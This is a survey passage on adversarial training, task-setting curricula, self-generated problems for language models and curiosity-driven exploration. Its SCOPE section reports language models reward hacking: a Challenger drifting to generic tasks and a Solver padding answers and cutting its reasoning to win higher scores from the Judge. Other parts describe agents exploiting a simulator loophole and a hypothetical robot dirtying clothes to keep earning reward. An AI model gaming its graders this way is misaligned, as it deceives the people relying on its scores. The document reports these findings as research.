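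Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, attribute the generator's tendency to leave out part of the data to the usual loss, which judges real and generated images separately. The discriminator needs only one boundary between the two groups, so the generator can reduce its loss by pushing all its images just past that boundary, wherever is easiest. They instead use an earlier "relativistic" loss, which scores each generated image by comparison with a real one. This in effect puts a boundary near every real example, so the generator no longer benefits from leaving some of them out.

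Stacked MNIST combines handwritten digits into 1,000 equally common types of image. With the same penalties to stabilise training, a generator trained with the classic loss produced 693 of these types, and one trained with the relativistic loss produced all 1,000. Both losses needed the full set of penalties, since training diverged early when only the discriminator's slope at real images was penalised. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of loss matters, but 1,000 known types are far easier to cover and count than the variety in ordinary photographs.

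GANs are no longer the main way to generate images. *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (2026) describes diffusion and flow matching, which build an image over many steps, as the dominant frameworks. Adversarial training now helps make them faster. In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) use a single adversarial loss to turn large text-to-image models into one-step versions. The one-step versions of two such models scored better than the originals on a standard measure of image quality.

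Li and colleagues' first long runs improved quickly, then oscillated and slowly got worse. The discriminator in ROAD reads each image through a random mixture of features from a fixed, pretrained network. With the mixture used in training, it separated real from generated images by about 5.0 on its own scale, but with a new random mixture the margin was about zero. Li and colleagues conclude that the generator and discriminator had adapted to one mixture, through which the generator's remaining faults were hard to detect. Redrawing the mixture every 5,000 steps stopped the decline. The discriminator had been updating all along, so training against an opponent that keeps learning can still stall.

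### Self-play and games that cycle

In self-play an agent trains against current or past copies of itself, so its opponents stay at about its own level as it improves. An agent that already wins 99.9% of its games against a fixed opponent has almost nothing left to learn from it.

The method assumes that an agent that beats its predecessor is stronger in general. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, work out when that holds. They write $\phi(v,w)$ for how well agent *v* does against agent *w*, with positive values for a win. A game is transitive if every agent has a rating *f* such that

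$$\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w).$$

"Stronger" then has a clear meaning, and if each new agent beats the one before it, the agents must be getting stronger. Chess is close enough to this case for ratings to work well.

Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example of a cyclic game. If an agent always plays rock, its successor learns to play paper, the next plays scissors, and the one after that plays rock again. Each generation beats the one before it, but the fourth is the same as the first. This is another form of the circling seen with *xy*. In a cyclic game, any agent that beats some opponents loses to others, so no single agent is best. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any game of the type they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Most games have both. An agent that does well in self-play can therefore still have weaknesses, and researchers have trained opponents that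 beat superhuman Go programs.

Their remedy is to improve a population instead of a single agent:

1. Play every agent in the population against every other and record the results in a table.
2. Compute a Nash equilibrium of the table, which is a mixture of agents that no member of the population can beat on average.
3. Train each agent in the mixture against the members that it already beats or ties with, weighted by their share of the mixture.
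4. Add the newly trained agents to the population and start again.

The training objective is adaptive, since it changes whenever the population does. Step 3 may look backwards, because one might expect an agent to work on its losses. But training rock to stop losing to paper makes it more like scissors, and doing this to all three agents pulls them towards the same middle. Training rock to beat scissors by more keeps it distinct. Balduzzi and colleagues show that the rule increases a quantity they call effective diversity:

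$$d = \sum_{i,j} p_i\,p_j\,\max(0,\phi(w_i,w_j)),$$

where $p_i$ is agent *i*'s share of the mixture. For rock, paper and scissors in equal shares, with a win worth 1, there are three winning pairs and *d* is 3 × ⅓ × ⅓, or ⅓. A population with one dominant agent scores zero. Because only agents in the equilibrium count, a population gets no credit for finding new ways to lose.

The researchers tested the method on two games in which players divide limited resources and cycles are common. In one, Colonel Blotto, each player spreads ten coins over three areas and wins an area by putting more coins on it. With the same training budget, the method beat ordinary self-play and two other population methods in both games. Self-play did worse partly because the researchers kept only its last agent. When they kept all the agents it had produced, self-play slightly outperformed the two other population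 methods in Blotto, though it still came last in the other game. The method being tested can also fail if every agent can exploit some quirk of one other agent, because the population can then fill up with specialists whose tricks work against nobody else.

### Strategies that emerged in stages and stopped

The best-known demonstration of self-play producing new behaviour is a game of hide-and-seek that Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, ran in a physics simulator. Hiders get a reward of 1 when all of them are out of sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them, and seekers get the reverse. The play area contains walls, movable boxes and ramps, and agents can lock objects in place. The seekers cannot move for the first 40% of each game. No reward depends on touching an object, but the agents learned to use them anyway:

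| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
| About 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the area |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

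The researchers had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps. The seekers could ride boxes because the simulator let agents push themselves along while standing on a box they were holding. In the last two stages, therefore, the seekers exploited a loophole in the simulated physics and the hiders learned to defend against it.

The sequence ended there, and Baker and colleagues accept that the space of strategies in this environment is bounded and will probably not yield a seventh stage. Fewer stages appeared when they varied the layouts less, and training never converged when they used batches of experience an eighth or a quarter of the usual size. On three of five tests of transfer to other tasks, agents trained on hide-and-seek learned faster and reached higher final scores than agents trained in other ways, but they had no such advantage on the other two.

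The agents created new problems for each other until the boxes and ramps allowed no more, so competition seems only to have delayed the point at which the problems ran out. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) argue in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* that every contest inside a fixed task has such a limit. They write that pushing an opponent off a pedestal or beating it at Go will never produce a system that can write poetry or invent mathematics, and they conclude that the environment has to change as well.

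### Setters that earn regret

The most direct way to build an adversarial task setter is to reward it whenever the learner fails. In a maze this goes wrong almost immediately, because the setter can wall off the exit, so the learner scores zero whatever it does and learns nothing. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) reports the same problem with a simulated hopping robot. Training worked while the adversary could apply only limited force. Once the limit was removed, the adversary made the task unsolvable and the robot's reward fell to zero for the rest of training.

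Their alternative, PAIRED, rewards the setter for the learner's regret. Exact regret requires knowing the best achievable return, which nobody does for a new maze, so PAIRED estimates it with a second agent. The learner is called the protagonist and the second agent the antagonist. Training repeats these steps:

1. The setter builds a maze by placing the agent, the exit and then the walls, one at a time.
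2. The protagonist and the antagonist each try the maze several times.
3. The regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the setter and the antagonist to increase the regret, and the protagonist to reduce it.

In an impossible maze both agents score zero, so the regret is zero and the setter earns nothing. If the shortest route takes 11 moves, the discount factor is 0.9, and only the antagonist gets out, its return and the regret are both about 0.31. If the protagonist also fails a maze that the antagonist solves in 5 moves, the regret there is about 0.59. The setter therefore earns most from the easiest maze that the protagonist cannot yet solve. Once the protagonist learns to solve it, that regret disappears and the setter has to find a harder maze.

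Dennis and colleagues proved that if training reaches an equilibrium in which the setter and antagonist jointly respond as well as possible, the protagonist's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret. They note that such training may not converge. The regret estimate also depends on the antagonist, so a maze that is solvable but too hard for both agents has an estimated regret of zero, just like an impossible one.

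In the experiments, PAIRED's mazes gradually became more complex, while the failure-rewarded setter's did not help the learner progress. The agents then faced mazes that people had designed and that were absent from training:

| Share of trials solved | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Setter rewarded for failure | 10% | 0% |
| Random tasks | 0% | 0% |

PAIRED was clearly better in this comparison, although its agents still failed most of the time. Each figure comes from only five training runs with ten trials each.

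Samvelyan's MAESTRO uses regret to choose both the opponent and the environment, and keeps a separate store of high-regret environments for each opponent. Samvelyan compared the regret of many pairings in a laser tag game and a racing game, and found that the opponent with the highest average regret and the environment with the highest average regret do not necessarily form the pair with the highest regret. A track may be difficult against one rival and trivial against another, so a curriculum that chooses opponents and environments separately can miss the most useful pairs.

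### POET

PAIRED trains one learner on whatever is hardest for it now. POET, from Wang and colleagues, keeps many environments and many agents at the same time. Each environment is an obstacle course for a simulated two-legged walker, with its own agent learning to cross it. A run starts with a flat course and an untrained agent, and then repeats three operations:

1. At intervals, POET makes altered copies of courses whose agents are doing well, for example with a wider gap or a taller stump. It discards copies that are too easy or too hard for the existing agents and adds the most novel of the rest. When the population is full, the oldest courses go into an archive, so that POET doesn't keep rediscovering them.
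2. Every agent goes on training on its own course.
3. At intervals, POET tries agents on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident agent, or does so after one step of further training, a copy of it takes over.

POET's third operation, transferring agents between courses, addresses deception. An agent may be stuck on a course with stumps because its gait is wrong and every small change makes it perform worse, while an agent on a different course has already developed a gait that works. No one has to identify in advance which courses will be useful stepping stones.

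Wang and colleagues report that direct training from scratch could not solve the hard courses that POET had invented and solved, and neither could a curriculum that led step by step towards them. Transfers between courses were important to the result, which supports the stepping-stone explanation. However, the comparison is biased in POET's favour because POET had already solved the test courses, so it doesn't show how POET would do on a course chosen by someone else.

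Dennis and colleagues criticise POET for generating and testing many environments that it then discards using a hand-set difficulty threshold. In their maze experiments they could test only an approximation of POET, which used a population of agents and a population of task setters rewarded when the agents failed. It did about as well as training on random tasks.

### Enhanced POET and its measure of continuing novelty

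The original POET describes each course with a few hand-picked numbers, such as the height of stumps, the width of gaps and the roughness of the ground. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Enhanced POET* that such a system must eventually run out of new courses. They replace the numbers with a small neural network that generates the terrain from its coordinates and can add ever finer detail.

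They also had to replace the measure of novelty, which compared the same hand-picked numbers. The new one compares courses by how the agents rank on them. Suppose three agents finish first, second and third on flat ground. Enhanced POET turns the ranks into the numbers −0.5, 0 and 0.5. If tall stumps reverse the order, the distance between the two courses is

$$\sqrt{(-0.5-0.5)^2 + 0^2 + (0.5-(-0.5))^2} \approx 1.41.$$

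If lengthening a stretch of flat ground doesn't change how the agents rank, the distance between the old and new courses is zero, however different they look. The method clips extremely low and high scores before ranking the agents, because such scores show only that an agent has failed outright or has nothing left to learn there. A course's novelty is its average distance from the five most similar courses. The measure uses no facts about terrain, so in principle it would work for any kind of task. But it can only detect differences that the current agents reveal. A course that requires a skill none of them has begun to develop may not change their ranking.

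The paper introduces ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, to test whether a run keeps innovating. A course counts if it was neither too easy nor too hard when POET created it, was novel enough to enter the population, and was later solved. If the count stops rising, the system has stopped producing new problems that it can learn to solve. In the experiments, the count for the original POET slowed as its simple courses ran out, while the count for the enhanced version kept rising until the end of the run.

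This is better evidence than a collection of impressive courses, because impossible or repeated tasks don't add to the count. But a count that is still rising at the end of a run may flatten later. ANNECS also counts all additions equally, so a thousand slightly different stumps that reshuffle the agents' ranking could score as well as a thousand new kinds of obstacle. Every course in these experiments was also built for a two-legged walker.

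### Intermediate difficulty and random tasks

Other task setters aim for intermediate difficulty without estimating regret. In AMIGo, which Campero and colleagues introduced in 2020, a teacher picks a place for the agent to reach. The teacher gains reward if the agent takes at least a set number of steps to get there, and loses reward if the agent gets there sooner or fails. The required number of steps rises during training. AMIGo solved maze-like tasks with rare rewards on which other exploration methods had failed.

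Goal GAN, from Florensa and colleagues (2018), produces goals with a generative adversarial network, a technique from image generation. It labels goals that the agent reaches sometimes but not always, then trains a generator to make more like them. The method helped simulated robots learn to reach points throughout a maze faster than picking goals uniformly at random. The setter-solver method of Racanière and colleagues (2019) also considers difficulty, but it requires the setter to propose valid goals, similar to ones the agent has already achieved, and to cover every level of difficulty rather than repeat a few convenient goals. This produced useful curricula in two- and three-dimensional worlds with sparse rewards, where random goals were often impossible.

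Comparisons with random tasks need care, because random generation works much better when the tasks are filtered. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) generated mazes at random, kept those on which the agent's estimated regret was high, and trained the agent only on those. Their agents did better than PAIRED's on unfamiliar mazes, even though their method had no learned task setter.

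Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, went further and examined what the regret estimates measure in practice. The estimates tracked the agent's success rate instead of its regret, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. In a simulated robot-navigation task, the leading curriculum methods had no clear advantage over plain random levels. The researchers then tried a simpler rule, which scores random levels by

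$$p(1-p),$$

where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. A level that the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, one that it solves 90% of the time scores 0.09, and one that it always or never solves scores zero. Training on the highest-scoring levels outperformed the established methods, including on mazes.

Dennis and colleagues' result therefore understated how well random generation can work, at least for mazes. Choosing well among random tasks seems to matter more than having an adversary build them. But this selection works only where useful tasks are common enough to appear in a random sample. A random string of characters, for instance, is almost never a solvable mathematics problem, so training a language model on new problems requires a better way to generate them.

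### Language models that write their own problems

Since 2025, several research groups have trained language models on problems that the models write themselves. The main difficulty is checking the answers. A maze simulator can detect whether the agent got out, but a model that writes a question may not be able to produce the right answer.

Absolute Zero, from Zhao and colleagues (2025), uses programming problems because a computer can run the code. One model writes a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program to find the output. The same model then has to work out the program, input or output from the other two. As the problem writer, it receives more reward for problems it seldom solves but none for those it never solves, so it cannot gain reward by setting impossible problems, as the maze setter could by walling off the exit. Training without outside problems raised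 a seven-billion-parameter model's average score on coding and mathematics tests by about ten points.

R-Zero, from Chengsong Huang and colleagues (2025), starts with two copies of one model. The Challenger writes mathematics problems and gets the highest reward when the Solver's repeated answers to a problem are evenly divided. The Solver trains on its own most common answer as if it were correct. This raised a four-billion-parameter model's score on mathematics tests by about 6.5 points, but as the problems became harder over three rounds, the share of these most common answers that were right fell from 79% to 63%. If that continued, the Solver would train on more and more of its own mistakes.

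Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, apply the approach to tasks without a single right answer, such as reports and plans. All three roles start from the same model. The Challenger reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task based on it. The Solver doesn't get the article and has to search for what it needs. The Judge, which never changes, uses the article to write a list of criteria and then marks the Solver's answers against them. If $\bar g$ is the Solver's average mark between 0 and 1, the Challenger's difficulty reward is

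$$\max\Big(0,\;1 - \frac{|\bar g - \tfrac12|}{\tfrac12}\Big).$$

A task with an average mark of 0.5 earns the full reward, 0.7 earns 0.6, and 0 or 1 earns nothing. Each round trains the Challenger and then the Solver. The table gives average scores over eight sets of open-ended tasks:

| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 30.9 | 33.0 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 43.1 |
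| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 35.8 | 37.9 | 38.5 |

By the third round, the models scored about as well as versions trained on roughly 9,000 problems that people had selected. They also improved by 8 to 14 points on short factual questions, which were not part of the training. But the third round brought the smallest gain for all three models, only 0.6 points for OLMo. All three scored slightly lower after the third round than after the second on WildBench, one of the eight test sets, which measures how well models help with ordinary users' requests. The gains are getting smaller, but three rounds are too few to establish where they end.

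Much of the later improvement came from the Challenger adapting. When Kwan and colleagues froze it after the first round, Qwen3-8B's score rose only from 39.7 to 40.5 over the next two rounds, compared with 43.1 when both roles kept learning. The Solver's average mark on the frozen Challenger's tasks climbed to 0.71 because the tasks had become too easy for it. With an adapting Challenger, the mark stayed close to 0.5.

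Adaptation alone did not prevent reward hacking in SCOPE, which also needed a filter that rejects tasks unrelated to the source article and a penalty for overlong answers. Without the filter, the Challenger drifted towards generic tasks, which earned it a high reward because they still received middling marks. Without the penalty, the Solver wrote longer and longer answers, which the Judge tended to score higher, and eventually cut its reasoning short to make room for them. With either one removed, the system performed about as well as the full version for two rounds, then fell below the untrained model in the third, to 37.4 without the filter and 32.8 without the penalty.

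## Curiosity as a reward

An intrinsic reward, computed from the agent's own experience, lets it keep learning when the task itself pays nothing. Most methods add this reward to the one from the environment:

$$r_t = e_t + \beta\, i_t.$$

Here $e_t$ is the task reward at step $t$, $i_t$ is the intrinsic reward, often called an exploration bonus, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the bonus. Some experiments drop $e_t$ and train the agent on the bonus alone.

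Random exploration is simpler. An ε-greedy agent usually makes the move it rates highest, but with a small probability ε it picks a move at random. It keeps no record of what it has tried, so its random picks are as likely to repeat a useless move as to try a new one. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down again, avoid an enemy and climb another ladder before earning any points. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that a standard ε-greedy agent still scored zero after 200 million frames.

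Designers can also shape the reward by hand, as with the distance score in the maze. But they have to know what progress looks like, and the distance score led the agent into a dead end. A curiosity bonus doesn't depend on where the exit is, so it can't steer the agent toward the wrong place for the exit, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer the exit to any other unfamiliar square.

### Six ways to compute a bonus

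| Signal | Bonus | Where it sends the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count | $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$ | To places it has seldom visited |
| Prediction error | $\lVert\hat\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_{t+1})\rVert^2$ | To places where it predicts badly what happens next |
| Random network distillation | $\lVert\hat f(s)-f(s)\rVert^2$ | To observations unlike those it has trained on |
| Information gain | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\theta\mid D,x)\,\Vert\,p(\theta\mid D)\big)$ | To observations that change its beliefs |
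| Learning progress | $\ell_n-\ell_{n+1}$ | To places where its predictions are improving |
| Empowerment | $\max_{p(a)} I(A;S')$ | To places where its actions make the most difference |

$N(s)$ is the number of visits to state *s*, $\phi$ converts an observation into a shorter list of features, and a hat marks a network's prediction. $D$ is the data so far, *x* is a new observation, and $p(\theta\mid D)$ is the agent's belief about how its environment works. $\ell_n$ is the prediction error after *n* updates, and $I(A;S')$ is how much information the agent's action gives about the next state.

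In the maze, a count bonus pays 1 for the first visit to a square, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth. Counting fails in a video game, where almost no screen appears twice in exactly the same form. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, therefore introduced pseudo-counts. They train a model that gives every screen a probability, and compare the probability $\rho$ of a screen before the model trains on it with the probability $\rho'$ afterwards. The pseudo-count is

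$$\hat N = \frac{\rho(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

If one more observation of a screen raises the probability the model assigns to it from 1% to 1.98%, the pseudo-count is 1. If the probability rises only to 1.01%, the model had already learned the screen well, and the pseudo-count is about 99. A screen that resembles familiar ones gets a high pseudo-count even on its first appearance.

To use prediction error as a reward, the agent trains a model to predict the next observation from the current one and its own action. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) found that predicting raw pixels worked badly, probably because small irrelevant details dominate the error. Predicting features of the observation worked much better, even when the features came from a network with random parameters.

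Random network distillation (RND), introduced by Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, uses two networks to detect new observations. The "target" network has random parameters that never change, and it turns each observation into a list of arbitrary numbers. The second network trains on the agent's experience to reproduce those numbers. It does so accurately only for observations similar to those it has already trained on, so a large error indicates that an observation is new.

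Information gain is closely related to counting. Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for the models they study, the information gained from a screen is at most $1/\hat N$, where $\hat N$ estimates how many times the agent has seen that screen. The agent therefore learns little from a familiar screen.

Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, differs from the other rewards in that it measures the agent's control over what happens next and doesn't decrease with experience. In the maze, where each move has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of squares the agent can choose to be in after one move. At S there are four, which gives 2 bits. In an upper corner of the pocket, two of the four moves run into walls and leave the agent where it is, so there are only three possible results, which gives about 1.58 bits.

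### A screen showing coin flips

Suppose that one room contains a screen showing a new fair coin flip at every step, and that another room is dark and never changes. The agent can only watch. After a long stay, the signals pay roughly this much per step:

| Signal | Coin screen | Dark room |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count | Falls towards 0 | Falls towards 0 |
| Prediction error | 0.25 for ever | 0 |
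| Random network distillation | Falls towards 0 | Falls towards 0 |
| Information gain | Falls towards 0 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0 |
| Empowerment | 0 | 0 |

If a screen shows fair coin flips, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction is 0.5 and its squared error is always 0.25. More data cannot reduce this error. As an agent rewarded for prediction error learns to predict the rest of its world, every other bonus drops below 0.25, and watching the screen earns the most. If the agent is instead rewarded for learning progress, meaning the reduction in its error, the screen gives a reward only at the beginning. A predictor that starts at 0.9 has an expected error of 0.41, so it can earn a total of 0.16 as its error falls to 0.25, and nothing after that.

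Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Burda and colleagues tested it in their large-scale study by adding a television that the agent could control to a 3D maze, and learning slowed drastically. The problem can also arise without a television. In the RND experiments, Burda and colleagues used a version of Montezuma's Revenge that sometimes repeats the player's previous move at random. An agent with a prediction-error bonus ended up going back and forth between two rooms because it could never predict whether one more step would take it across the boundary.

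One remedy is to predict only features that the agent's actions affect, so that a television across the room doesn't influence the bonus. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out that this fails once the agent has a remote control. A count-based bonus soon fades for one coin, which has only two outcomes, but not for a screen full of static. Even a hundred coins have about 10<sup>30</sup> possible patterns, so nearly every pattern is new and exact counts stay too low for the bonus to fade. RND's prediction target isn't random, since the target network always gives the same output for the same picture, but endless static still supplies pictures that the predictor hasn't trained on.

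Learning progress deals with the cause, but it is hard to measure. Comparing a model's error before and after an update requires the old model, and the difference on a single observation can be mostly due to chance. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) train a second network to estimate the previous model's average error. The bonus is the logarithm of that estimate minus the logarithm of the current error.

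They compared this with other bonuses in Mountain Car, a simple simulation of a car in a valley, by measuring how many of 100 combinations of position and speed the agent reached. In the noisy version, an extra control replaced the agent's observation with random numbers.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
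| Prediction error on features the agent affects | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |

Noise reduced exploration least for learning progress, but without noise, learning progress explored less than several other methods. Its lead over model disagreement in the noisy version is also uncertain, because each figure is an average of five runs that varied widely. A skill that takes a long time to show any improvement gives no reward at first, just like a coin flip, so the agent may give up on it too soon. Noise tests don't measure this weakness.

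### Curiosity as a contest

*Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments* (Herrmann, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) presents curiosity as a form of adversarial training. In a system that Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 1990, a controller chooses actions and a world model predicts their results. The model is trained to reduce its prediction error, and the controller is rewarded for that same error, so the two networks have opposite objectives. The controller therefore learns to choose actions whose results the model cannot yet predict well.

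Herrmann and colleagues regard generative adversarial networks as a special case of artificial curiosity, with the generator as controller and the discriminator as model. Each trial is very short, and the environment returns only 1 or 0, depending on whether the generator's output is in a given set. The structures match, but the desired outcomes are opposite. A GAN has succeeded when the discriminator can do no better than ½ on any image, whereas an exploring agent whose model can do no better than ½ is stuck in front of the coin screen.

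Schmidhuber's proposed solution in 1991 was to reward the controller for the model's improvement instead of its error. Then, as Herrmann and colleagues put it, "Both the totally predictable and the fundamentally unpredictable will get boring." In a 1997 version, two learners designed small computations and bet on the results. The winner received 1 and the loser received −1, so neither could gain from a computation whose result both could predict or neither could.

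Later work uses discriminators to guide exploration. In *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020), a robot tries the actions whose predicted results a discriminator rates least realistic, on the assumption that its prediction model is weakest there. The method's advantage over other curiosity methods grew as the researchers reduced the computation available.

Herrmann and colleagues also argue that a bonus won't distract an agent from its task for long, because a discovery yields the bonus only once while the task reward keeps coming. This is right for bonuses that wear off in a world the agent can fully learn, but it is less reassuring when training ends before they have worn off.

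### The dark room

All six signals send the agent out of the dark room if there is anything more rewarding elsewhere. The dark-room problem arises for agents that minimise surprise, as the free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience, proposes that organisms do. Surprise here has a technical meaning:

$$\text{surprise} = -\log p(o),$$

where $p(o)$ is the probability the agent gave to its observation *o*. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017) stresses that this differs from the feeling of surprise. With logarithms to base 2, every coin flip costs the agent 1 bit. In the dark room each observation has a probability of nearly 1 and costs almost nothing, so the agent would do best to go in and stay there.

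*Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an agent that builds a model of its environment as it explores. Under the usual formula, the agent would choose the actions from which it expected to learn least. The paper therefore changes a scaling parameter during this phase so that the agent prefers actions likely to improve its model, which in effect makes it curious.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) mentions another possible answer, that humans evolved to leave dark rooms because doing so helped them survive. That may explain human behaviour, but it relies on a preference that does not come from minimising surprise. The paper also extends the problem to any agent that maximises an internal reward. A robot rewarded for washing dirty clothes might dirty clean ones to keep washing. For an agent rewarded for prediction error, the coin screen is a dark room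 in this wider sense, because the reward there never runs out.

### The Atari record

Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test of exploration bonuses. These are mean scores, apart from the human average:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Prediction-error bonus, 2018 | 400 |
| No bonus, 2018 | 2,497 |
| Pseudo-counts, 2016 | about 3,700 |
| Average human player | 4,753 |
| Random network distillation, 2018 | 8,152 |
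| Go-Explore, 2020 | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore with hand-picked game features, 2020 | 1,731,645 |

Bellemare and colleagues' agent learned to navigate 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run reached 6,600 points. RND was the first method to beat the average human without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. One RND run visited all 24 rooms and scored 17,500 points. Without the game score to guide it, an RND agent still consistently found more than half of the rooms.

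RND handled short-term choices well, such as whether to touch an object, but not long-term plans. To finish the first level, a player has to keep two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on nearer doors for immediate points. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving the keys was too small to make up for forgoing those points, so the agent only rarely stumbled on this strategy.

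Curiosity alone can produce competent play in many games. In Burda and colleagues' large-scale study, agents that never saw the score still collected more points than random agents in 70–75% of the Atari games, depending on the features used. They did worse than random agents in some games, including Ice Hockey. In Breakout, where the player breaks bricks with a ball, longer runs of hits leave more complicated patterns of bricks, while losing returns the agent to a familiar screen that gives it little reward. The agent therefore learns to avoid losing. The researchers suggest that games suit curious agents because game designers are good at leading players from one new thing to the next. If so, curiosity would work less well in environments that nobody has designed.

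Many of the apparent gains from bonuses shrink in a controlled comparison. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) gave several bonuses to the same strong learning agent, Rainbow, and trained each version on 200 million frames. The bonuses clearly beat ε-greedy exploration on Montezuma's Revenge, but the 2016 pseudo-counts did as well as newer methods. On five of the six hard games tested, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy. They generally hurt performance on easy games, where pseudo-counts lowered the score in all but one.

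Earlier results were already uneven. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) found faster learning with a prediction-error bonus across 14 games, but a lower score on Q\*bert. The game changed too abruptly for the predictor to keep up, so nearly every state earned about the same bonus. Bellemare and colleagues added pseudo-counts to a weaker agent than Rainbow, and it failed to learn in 10 of 60 games instead of 15.

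Ali Taïga and colleagues conclude that some progress credited to exploration came from better learning agents. Their test put RND at a disadvantage because they left out techniques that had been critical to its original score and trained it on about a tenth as many frames. They also tuned every bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, as other researchers commonly did. The results are good evidence that success on that game does little to predict success on others, but weaker evidence of how well bonuses work with long training.

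### Losing track of promising places

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2019) attributes the failures of exploration bonuses to two main problems, the first of which it calls detachment. An agent that starts between two large mazes might explore half of the west maze, using up the novelty there, then wander into the east maze and explore all of it. The unexplored half of the west maze is still novel, but the path back to it is now familiar and gives no bonus. The network may also have forgotten how to get there while training on the east maze.

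The second, derailment, happens when an agent fails to get back to a promising place. Agents usually explore by adding random moves to what they have learned, and those moves can take them off a long route before they reach the end. If each move has a 5% chance of going wrong and any mistake is fatal, a route of 100 moves succeeds only about 0.6% of the time.

Go-Explore stores the places it has found in an archive and repeats these steps:

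1. Choose a place from the archive, with a preference for those that seem promising, for example because the agent has seldom visited them.
2. Return to it without any random moves.
3. Explore from there, usually by acting at random for a while.
4. Add any new places to the archive, along with the moves that led to them. If the agent has found a better route to a known place, replace the old one.

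Similar screens count as one place, or cell. The 2019 version shrinks each screen to 11 × 8 grey pixels with a few brightness levels, then groups screens that look identical. Without some grouping, almost every frame would count as new. In the main version, the agent returns to a cell by restoring a saved game state. A second phase then trains a network to imitate the best routes under random disturbances, since a memorised list of moves would fail as soon as anything changed.

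*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) tested an improved version of Go-Explore on 11 Atari games that were hard to explore or on which earlier methods scored below humans. It beat the average human score on all 11. On Pitfall, where earlier methods had scored no points under the same conditions, it averaged 6,954.

The strongest evidence for their explanation comes from a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf. A count-based agent used the same cells as Go-Explore and trained on a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore's exploration phase, but it never learned to grasp the object reliably and never earned the reward. Go-Explore found a solution for every shelf, and 99% of the networks trained on its routes worked reliably. The two methods used the same definition of novelty, so the difference must come from how they searched.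 However, Go-Explore could return to saved states, which gave it a large advantage that a physical robot would not have.

Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a version that returns to each cell by playing instead of loading a saved state. It scored 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge, so the method can work without saved states. But it defined its cells using hand-picked features, such as the character's position and the keys it held. Comparable features raised the score of the version with saved states about 40-fold, from 43,791 to 1,731,645. An archive prevents forgetting, but the agent's success still depends heavily on how people define the cells.

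### Exploration bonuses for language models

Since 2025, researchers have applied similar bonuses to language models. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions. The model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the correct ones more likely. This tends to concentrate the model's probability on a few ways of answering, and the model can stop trying alternatives before it has found the best one.

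Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, add two bonuses to the reward for correct answers. The first uses perplexity, which measures how unlikely the model found its own answer:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t)\Big),$$

where *T* is the number of tokens in the answer and $p(y_t)$ is the probability the model gave to token *t*. If every token had a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.1, and if every token had 0.5, it is 2. A correct answer that the model found unlikely therefore earns more than its standard solution, which encourages variety. A confident wrong answer earns less than a hesitant one, which discourages overconfidence. The second bonus comes from several estimates of how well an answer will turn out, and is larger when they disagree. Dai and colleagues relate it to visit counts. Together the bonuses raised accuracy on problems from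 AIME, an American mathematics competition, by about three percentage points over standard training.

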